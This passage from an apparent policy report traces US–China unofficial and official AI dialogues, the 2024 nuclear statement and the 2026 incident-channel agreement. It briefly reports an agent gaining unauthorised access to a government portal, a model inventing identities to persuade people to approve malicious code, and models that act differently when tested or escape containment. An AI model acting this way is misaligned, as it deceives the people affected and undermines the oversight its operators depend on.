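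By the participants' reasoning, a trusted messenger would not be enough to assure the other side that an intrusion was not deliberate. Evidence would have to exist before the accident, and the other side would need some reason to accept it.

In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finish a set of standards for testing military AI, including standards for how a country should investigate an accident. Neither government was likely to let the other lead such an investigation, so the group looked for standards that would let an outsider trust the result. In one uncomfortable exchange at a meeting, a Chinese official said, possibly joking, that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough and that one American might die as a result.

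The standards appeared that December as CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a set of 22 practices that followed nearly two years of discussion. One is for governments and international agencies to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI and correcting their causes. The biology group took until December 2025 to produce its 20 recommendations. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including four with bases in China. The group asked each government to name one agency as the official technical contact for other governments on AI safety and its overlap with biology. This modest request suggests that foreign experts could not easily tell whom to approach.

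The American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before travelling, and planned to meet officials again afterwards. The unnamed participant said that former officials could also debrief old colleagues over a beer, and he hoped the Chinese did something similar. He assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, but he didn't mind because a report sent straight through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

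He may be right about the speed. But an intelligence officer reports a foreigner's words along with a guess at his motives, and a warning passed on this way could look like an attempt to mislead.

### A widening network

These series are part of a larger network. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), published a week before the September summit, former officials and experts described active unofficial contacts and growing shared concern about AI's dangers. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, joined several such discussions in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. Shanahan noticed that the Chinese still saw themselves as behind in some areas but now thought AI too important not to discuss.

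Some of the other dialogues involve more senior people. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) held the third meeting of its AI series by video in February 2025. According to CPIFA's *The Third Meeting* (2025), the Chinese delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and a senior vice president of Baidu. Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, led the Americans. Chinese leaders also meet visitors who come for general security and political dialogues. Global Times' *Chinese VP Han Zheng meets US delegation* (2025) reports that the vice president received the American members of a high-level track two dialogue in Beijing in June 2025.

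More specialised groups now also discuss AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington includes AI in an economic dialogue. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) records a meeting of American and Chinese experts on those two subjects in Vienna in December 2025.

Specialists at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace want exchanges closer to the work of AI laboratories. Matt Sheehan, who co-directs its China AI Initiative, suggested at an October 2026 event that the two sides compare methods for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and for building sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). He also hoped that the official talks would produce a way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. The technical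 exchanges could begin without either government promising restraint, and they would introduce some of the engineers who might later need each other's help.

The two countries have fewer separate channels than the number of meetings suggests, because the same people attend several of them. Zhang Ling, one of the retired colonels on the Tsinghua team, has also taken part in INHR's dialogue, according to INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025). Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed IDAIS statements and were also in the Foreign Affairs institute's delegation. If Beijing told its experts to stop talking to Americans, several of these channels could close at once.

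### Evidence of influence on official policy

Participants often say that their talks prepared the ground for official ones. The best support for this comes from a case unrelated to AI. China cut off direct talks between the two militaries in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, told NPR that the administration used track two dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. The administration then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart the military talks.

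Beran is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs such dialogues, so she has some interest in their reputation. But she was the official responsible, and she describes a specific use. Unofficial participants can evidently carry a proposal when a government asks them to. In this case, the two governments had many months, and officials still had to negotiate the result.

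The evidence is weaker for the agreement to start an AI dialogue, which Biden and Xi made at the same 2023 summit. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's seven main results without track two. The subject was complicated, he said, and officials had to feel comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says only that its teams had worked discreetly, in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

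Nothing in the public record confirms that these talks put AI on the summit's agenda. The two governments had other reasons to discuss it. ChatGPT had made AI a concern for governments everywhere, and both countries had signed a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit two weeks earlier. The dialogues may well have made the proposal easier for officials to accept, but AI might have been on the agenda without them.

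Participants have a stronger claim to have influenced the November 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings wrote that spring, months before the two presidents agreed on the principle, that its American and Chinese experts had reached the same understanding. Shanahan went further, telling NPR that the statement "was only possible" because of years of quiet track two discussion. Forrest, whose foundation paid for some of that discussion, attributed the progress to the glossary.

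Forrest's version is hard to believe because the teams published their first glossaries less than three months before the presidents met, while Sullivan says the statement took more than a year. Sullivan's timetable also raises doubts about the explanation in Concordia AI's newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which credits the official talks in Geneva with producing the statement. If the statement took more than a year, work on it began before those talks.

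The negotiators could have learned of the experts' agreement from the observers, the summary reports or old colleagues. Officials in both governments could also have arrived at the principle on their own, since it is fairly obvious. The public record doesn't show which happened. Kahl was more careful than Shanahan at the Brookings webinar, saying only that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it.

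The dialogues deserve at most limited credit for preparing the Geneva meeting. Hass, who had taken part in the unofficial talks for years, told a Brookings podcast that the official session was "shambolic". After five years of discussion among experts, the two governments still arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

### What former officials know and what they lack

Former officials know how a message moves through a government, including which office handles China, which handles cyberattacks, and who has to approve a paper before it reaches the president's advisers. They can also put a request in terms an official can act on. A scientist might send a long description of a model's behaviour, whereas someone like Kahl or Beran would know to begin with the decision the government has to make that night.

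On the American side, this knowledge lasts longer than access to government. Kahl and Beran served under Biden, and the Trump administration may be less receptive to their calls. But career officials and serving officers who worked with them may still be in place, and a warning could start with one of those people. Edelman told the podcast that track two could never claim better access than official talks, but he hoped it offered better ideas, since people in government rarely have time for long dialogues or detailed studies.

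These participants would have more trouble judging the technical content of a warning. Of the 17 people on the Tsinghua list, only one appears to lead a technical laboratory. Others have followed military AI for years, and Tsinghua CISS describes a working group that studied emergency responses to incidents involving AI weapons. But a lawyer or a retired colonel would need an engineer's help to tell whether a model had escaped.

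Some participants could quickly find a technical expert to explain a warning. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading American developers, and the Foreign Affairs institute's series includes technology executives. On the Chinese side, Fu Ying helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and has signed three of the IDAIS statements. She could ask a scientist such as Andrew Yao what a warning meant, and as a former vice foreign minister she would know which officials to call about it.

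## Official talks from Geneva in 2024 to the incident channel of 2026

The officials whom Fu Ying or Colin Kahl might call about a warning have rarely discussed AI with each other. After Geneva, they did not discuss it again until September 2026, when they met in New York days before the agreement on the incident channel. The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work.

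### From Woodside to Geneva

The idea of an emergency line is older than the talks. Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) covered this in two sentences. A Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), describes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, as apparently serious about a channel between the two capitals, "a red phone for AI in case of emergencies". Sullivan told the newspaper that both men accepted the need for cooperation in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process.

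The two governments described the agreement differently from the start. According to the White House readout, quoted in a Carnegie Endowment (2023) commentary, the leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI among the subjects for cooperation, alongside counter-narcotics.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after six months of preparation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with America, led the Chinese side. China also sent agencies with technical knowledge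 in a supporting role: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate.

The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but their readouts otherwise had little in common. The American side reported raising the misuse of AI, including by China, and described open communication about AI risks as part of "responsibly managing competition". The Chinese side reported objecting strongly to American restrictions on China's AI sector, including export controls on chips.

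The conversation seems to have gone worse than the readouts suggest. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. They also suggested joint AI research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), but American officials were likely to refuse these on the same security grounds they gave for restricting chip exports. Sullivan thought Chinese officials instinctively saw a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology.

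Singer (2026), who convenes track two dialogues for the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Geneva talks failed because the delegations were mismatched. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, draw the lesson that each delegation should pair senior officials with real technical experts.

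That advice is sound, but better delegations would not have removed the main obstacle, which was that Beijing wanted relief from export controls and Washington would not offer it. Singer himself thinks the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. With an agreed agenda, the two sides might have disagreed in a more orderly way and perhaps had some useful technical discussion, but Beijing would still have had little reason to consider the meeting a success.

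The harshest accounts also come mostly from Americans. Geopolitechs judged the tone fairly positive and said the session was for "setting up the table", so nobody should have expected results. Both sides signalled that they wanted to continue. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, proposed that the governments next compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values. Geopolitechs later reported an agreement to hold a second round, but it never took place.

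China-US Focus was already sceptical that month about an AI hotline, because earlier US–China crisis lines had worked badly. It expected the most productive talks on military AI to go on outside government.

### The nuclear statement and the lapse of 2025

The main agreement of this period, a single sentence, came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. According to Geopolitechs, the White House announced that both sides agreed humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

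The sentence concerns only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not tasks such as sorting early-warning data. Some descriptions of it are broader. The Los Angeles Times, for example, reported an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In essays summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he proposes that the two governments agree on more specific red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

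Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal", since it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. It gave officials on both sides a shared principle but no new way to reach each other in an emergency, such as a malfunction of an AI system in one country's warning network.

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. He found its officials much more inclined to leave AI alone and said "they didn't seem particularly interested in it". Through 2025 the two governments argued mainly about chips and access to computing power. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an April 2025 report from Sandia National Laboratories, called the results of the official talks so far "modest".

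Some well-connected Chinese experts publicly called for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for an official dialogue at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. But in May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said most of them thought of AI as a winner-take-all race.

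### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The administration changed course within a few weeks in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. People in government and industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. Anthropic itself had warned the administration about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of America's largest banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses, and was worried enough afterward to recommend government reviews of future models. The White House then reassured technology companies that any reviews would be voluntary.

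American officials told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were also alarmed. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said even before its release that they might never catch up.

Another reason Singer thought the prospects were better than in 2024 was that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. If Chinese officials could read such findings from a laboratory in Shanghai, they no longer had to rely on an American delegation's claims about the danger.

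Mistrust remained high. In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Remler doubted Chinese officials' suggestion that their country had simply chosen not to pursue the most advanced systems. American critics also feared that Beijing would again win concessions by pleading that it was behind.

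Even so, officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump travelled to Beijing in mid-May. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a line for AI like those it had with China on other sensitive matters, but that its form was "yet to be determined". On 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

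The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Trump and Bessent had both discussed the idea on television, describing it differently. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard to put in place "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol for best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. He later ranked the planned talks among the trip's three most important achievements.

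In Geneva the Americans had wanted to discuss the most extreme risks, including loss of control. Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and criminals. Beijing could accept that aim more easily, since it presents both governments as potential victims. But a channel designed for warnings about third parties might work less well when a government has to admit that a laboratory on its own territory has lost control of a model.

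Bessent's prominence reflected another change. Diplomats had run the first round of AI talks, but the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating them, according to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters. The trade teams met often and had kept talking through years of disputes, so they offered a fairly stable connection. According to the commentary, they were also likely to pull the dialogue towards export controls, which had divided the delegations in Geneva.

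Several Chinese participants in unofficial dialogues had meanwhile been arguing for something like an incident line. On 12 May, before the presidents met, Xiao Qian warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She recommended exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, and ways of communicating about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan supported the reciprocal reporting of safety incidents but said that China would not accept a framework written by the United States alone. Their essays show that the idea of a channel was already respectable among Chinese experts. They are weak evidence that the experts brought the channel about, because American officials were exploring the same idea at the time.

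Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. In late July, nine weeks after the Chinese announcement, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the governments were still settling the dates.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. The bank had lent the rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). All four deal mainly with economic policy. Their staffs continued the talks on Monday.

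Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty, and said more openness between the world's two leading AI powers was "very important". Greer said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion. That excluded the subject that had dominated the Geneva talks, which still mattered to Beijing.

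The Chinese side disclosed little. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The official readout, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges but did not address the American proposal. Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing had evidently accepted that trade negotiators would handle AI, at least for now.

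Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", which was close to Bessent's aim in May. Both governments had recently dismissed stronger warnings about AI. Trump had called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of spreading fear to help the United States.

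The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. Each account has a three-sentence passage on AI, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American one.

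| Point | American passage | Chinese passage |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

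These passages clearly derive from a common text. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which makes sense only if the New York meeting counted as the first. The American deadline is slightly looser than the Chinese one, because a meeting in October would have satisfied it.

The difference in names is more awkward. The White House said that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese document contains no such agreement and refers to AI throughout. Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the two passages probably cover the same technology. But researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so a Chinese duty officer alerted to an "SI incident" might imagine something much more alarming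 than a coding agent that had broken into a network. The two governments could easily avoid this confusion by agreeing on the form of the alert in advance.

The passages on the channel are almost identical. Each records an agreement to establish a channel, but neither gives an opening date, names an office or specifies a type of incident. Both also omit the threshold Bessent had proposed in New York, that an incident should amount to a national security event. Beijing may have objected to the threshold, or the negotiators may have run out of time and settled for a general phrase.

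The AI agreement is seventh of the eight Chinese points, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. According to a separate paragraph of the document, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI-guided military drone attacked the wrong target, the news could reasonably go through either the military line or the AI line, and the published Chinese text does not specify which. Sending an alert through both lines at once, with slightly different wording, could cause confusion.

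Reactions to the summit were restrained. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts welcomed new working groups that might stop disputes from escalating. On 28 September, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

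### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

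These aims go well beyond keeping models away from criminals. In May, Singer had recommended testing before release as a starting point, and human control had been part of the American agenda in Geneva. The emphasis on misunderstanding also fits the case in which one government must assure the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. Seven weeks after the summit, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up, and he did not announce that it had opened.

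Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite serious tensions. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Negotiators can keep export controls out of the AI dialogue, but they cannot prevent a new restriction from raising tensions around the time it meets.

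Bessent reported the clearest result on AI the following day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement sounds much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, which dealt with a single type of weapon, but its exact scope is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" and "major" operations. A routine decision to jam a radar or intercept a drone would fall under the first phrase but probably not the others.

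He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Bessent saw no contradiction between this competition and the military agreement. A Chinese official might find it harder to separate the two, especially when an alert about a cyberattack comes from a government that blames Chinese models for such attacks.

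### The state of the channel in December 2026

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation, or a meeting of officials alongside it, as the second exchange. The Reuters report on his return, which AsiaOne carried on 21 November, covers AI, chips and trade but does not mention a session of the dialogue. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agricultural group would meet soon.

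No public document identifies who would answer an alert, but recent history suggests two candidates on each side. Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team negotiated the agreement and speak to each other often. The State Department, the National Security Council and China's Foreign Ministry ran the Geneva talks and have more experience with security crises.

Either choice would leave a gap. He Lifeng and Bessent have ready access to their presidents, which would help with a proposal that both countries suspend a type of training run. But a trade official who receives a warning about a model spreading across foreign servers would still need to find the people who can disconnect them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the underlying difficulty to a lack of matching institutions. Responsibility for AI is scattered across agencies in both countries.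 Each side needs bodies that can assess a model, agree on risk thresholds, and have enough authority to keep a promise. The roadmap envisages separate technical and political channels instead of a single office.

The definition of an incident is equally open. Bessent's proposal in New York covered national security events, the summit texts refer only to AI or SI incidents, and his November speech referred to serious ones. Each wording would cover different cases. In June 2026, for instance, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would probably have called the intrusion a national security matter at once. Washington might have seen it as a company's mistake with little lasting damage and decided that it did not meet the US threshold.

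In a second, even harder case from that summer, an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. An engineer would see this as a serious warning sign, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Under a threshold based on damage or national security, officials could reasonably decide not to report it. A rule that covered such behaviour would bring earlier warnings, but also many more alerts, most of which would require no action from the other government.

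The published texts also do not specify what must happen after an alert. They contain no deadline for sending one and no duty to acknowledge it, share logs or help contain the system. Bessent's phrase "alerting each other" suggests simple notification, as does his assurance in New York that the arrangement was nothing like a treaty. The governments may have agreed on procedures in private, as they often do for sensitive lines. If they have not, an official who receives the first alert will have to decide during the incident what it obliges his government to do.

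Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish some of these details. According to the Asia Society's roadmap, a full set of arrangements would take at least one to two years.

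## Three views of what unofficial ties can do in an emergency

The two governments have published so little about the incident channel that experts who already know each other might still matter in an emergency. People who follow the talks disagree about how much to expect of these unofficial ties. Some see them as a backup for times when official contact is difficult. Others think they can help prepare and inform an official channel but never replace one. Sceptics would rely on neither unofficial ties nor an official channel, because they expect the other side to use talks to bargain, gather intelligence or give false reassurance.

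Most of these people were discussing dialogue in general rather than an AI emergency, and some of their best evidence comes from cases involving nuclear weapons, Iran or Russia. Several hold more than one of these views. Xiao Qian, for example, values the dialogues both for keeping a channel open and for preparing official talks.

### A reserve channel

Xiao and Zhu wrote in 2024 that when official communication "is not smooth", unofficial dialogues can keep channels open and give policymakers information. They had their own project with Brookings in mind. The introduction to the Tsinghua podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* goes a little further and suggests that keeping channels open may itself become an important way of managing risk.

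On the American side, Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the "whole point" of track two is candid discussion between countries that might not be able to have it officially. Governments can also disown what private people say. According to The Wire China, the retired American officers who went to Beijing in November 2023 included Curtis Scaparrotti, once NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. If their exploratory talks had gone badly, the White House could have described them as private visitors.

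Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* makes the fullest argument for using such ties in a crisis. The charity has helped fund several of these dialogues, including $100,000 for the Brookings series, so it has a stake in their success. The paper describes two ways they could help. If a meeting happened to fall during a crisis, participants could use it to share information. More plausibly, participants who had exchanged phone numbers, and perhaps become friends, could call each other when something went wrong.

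In a scenario from Founders Pledge, one country's intelligence agencies notice that the other has gathered a lot of computing power, apparently to train a transformative AI model. Scientists from the first country contact eminent colleagues in the second to find out if this is true. If those colleagues think the training run may be unsafe, the first government can raise the alarm and press for a pause. This would be much faster than arranging an official inspection. But it depends on a scientist being willing to tell a foreigner about a secret national project, which could be a crime in either country.

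The charity's real example is stronger. In the summer of 2020, parts of the PLA apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea, as an "October surprise" before the American election. A former US policymaker who was at the Pentagon at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first signalled this fear through track two and track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The message reached the Pentagon's leaders, who used the official defence telephone link to reassure the Chinese side. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

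If this account is right, unofficial participants have already carried an urgent Chinese message to people who could act on it. But the account comes from one unnamed person, and the Pentagon may have learned of the fear in other ways. The fear seems to have lasted for weeks or months, whereas an escaped model might leave only hours to respond. The unofficial contacts also carried only the alarm, while a serving general gave the reassurance over an official line.

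Another argument for keeping unofficial ties in reserve is that nobody can build them quickly. CIPS's *China-Canada Dialogue* (2021), a commentary by a participant in some of the unofficial talks between Iran and the United States, recalls that for years these talks were little more than forums for statements. When both governments became serious about a nuclear deal during President Obama's second term, a few of the dialogues soon attracted different participants and began producing ideas that the official negotiators used. Had the organisers given up earlier, the channels would not have existed "when the need for them became acute". Founders Pledge adds that American political appointees who lose their jobs after an election can join a dialogue and keep its work going until their party returns to power.

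The 2024 China-US Focus essay on the Geneva talks indirectly supports the idea of unofficial ties as a backup channel. It expresses doubts about an AI hotline, calls simulations of AI-related conflicts "especially valuable", and recommends bringing in more people from universities and industry. The essay doesn't propose that these people carry messages. But if its doubts about hotlines are justified, people who had rehearsed a crisis together might be among the few still able to reach each other in a real one.

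Founders Pledge points out that the Logan Act, a US law from 1799, criminalises some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments. An American professor could presumably pass on a warning without much legal risk, but it would be unwise to bargain over the response.

### Preparing an official line

Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman have both worked in the White House. In their Brookings podcast, Hass said he had heard doubts about track two in government and since leaving it. Edelman replied that participants "are not the government", and that this matters "for better and for worse". He hopes track two will produce better ideas, but he doesn't claim that it offers better access.

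Edelman compared track two with a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity in which he had served for years. The experts try to anticipate where policy is going and reach some common understanding, and governments can then adopt part of the result or none of it. Neither man discussed an emergency, but their account leaves little room for a participant to act as a messenger, since a government cannot take its time over an urgent warning as it can over a policy idea.

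Founders Pledge calls this kind of preparation a "diplomatic subsidy", because outsiders do work for which diplomats lack the time or expertise. Its main example is the negotiations over a nuclear test ban around 1960. Each side needed a way to distinguish earthquakes from secret nuclear tests, but Soviet participants disliked the American proposal for human inspectors. At the Pugwash meetings, scientists suggested sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes", instead. The governments never used the boxes, but two senior American officials credited the idea with a breakthrough in the stalled talks.

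There is also a little statistical evidence. Founders Pledge cites an analysis of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official efforts were generally more effective than unofficial ones. Official efforts were also about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts supported them. Founders Pledge rightly treats this as weak evidence, because conflicts that attract both kinds of mediation may differ from other conflicts.

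Chinese state media describe the process similarly. A week after the September 2026 summit, the state broadcaster's commentary account, Yuyuan Tantian, interviewed people in the American AI world and track two participants. According to CCTV News' *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), experts can form a consensus in track two and pass it to policy circles, and decision-makers can then confirm it. The article's example is the incident channel, one of the "low-hanging fruit" on which experts already agreed. Xiao Qian told the broadcaster that the channel and preventing the misuse of AI both served China's interests.

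The two founders of AI Safety Connect, an organisation with close ties to the United Nations, said they had long worked for such a channel and called the agreement a positive first step. They are now discussing a reporting system with Chinese and American colleagues. Laboratories in the two countries could use it to talk to each other while coordinating with their governments. This would give people outside government a larger role than Edelman described, though still under an official arrangement.

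The broadcaster also found that much preparation remained. Zhu Yan, a Chinese researcher who has worked with Western AI safety groups, pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". China's cybersecurity standards committee sorts AI risks into those arising from the technology itself, from its use, and from its wider effects on society. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's classification, which the article uses as the American example, has seven categories. Americans in track two often asked whether Chinese companies, experts and ordinary people worried about AI escaping human control, but the two sides drew different conclusions from the answers. The article therefore recommends that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report and how quickly.

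Some Chinese writing on earlier exchanges suggests why unofficial ties might work poorly without official ones. One China-US Focus essay attributes the poor results of exchanges during the pandemic partly to meeting online and partly to the lack of clear endorsement and authorisation from official talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua project kept meeting during those years, so a dialogue can survive such a period. But if the essay is right, participants may have had much less influence when a reserve channel would have been most useful. Another China-US Focus essay, on the intergovernmental AI talks, describes a continuing role for unofficial dialogues in stimulating the official ones and drawing in scientists and companies.

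In *Ahead of Beijing*, the Americans Kelly and Beall describe their visits to Shanghai and Beijing before the May 2026 summit as this sort of work. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who handled cybersecurity on the National Security Council staff. In discussions about loss of control, the two men tried out frameworks, built relationships and looked for common ground, which they call "exactly the kind of foundation that serious dialogue requires".

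MacCarthy and Schonander would have officials handle urgent contact. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet regularly, and perhaps to commit to contacting each other between meetings if something extraordinary happens. The person receiving a warning would then be both an expert and an official. Few such people exist now. The Asia Society roadmap describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test models often lack the power to make decisions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the government's largest pool of experts on testing frontier models, but it examines them under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. Until governments close this gap, officials who receive a warning may still need outsiders to explain what it means.

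### Reasons to rely on neither

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks is impossible, though she sees a narrow opening. Some doubters distrust official talks, others distrust unofficial ones, and few address both.

After the May summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. He was talking about the official dialogue, which two other senators, Democrat Andy Kim and Republican James Lankford, were open to. An unofficial meeting with scientists from AI companies would presumably worry him at least as much, because those scientists know the secrets he wants to protect.

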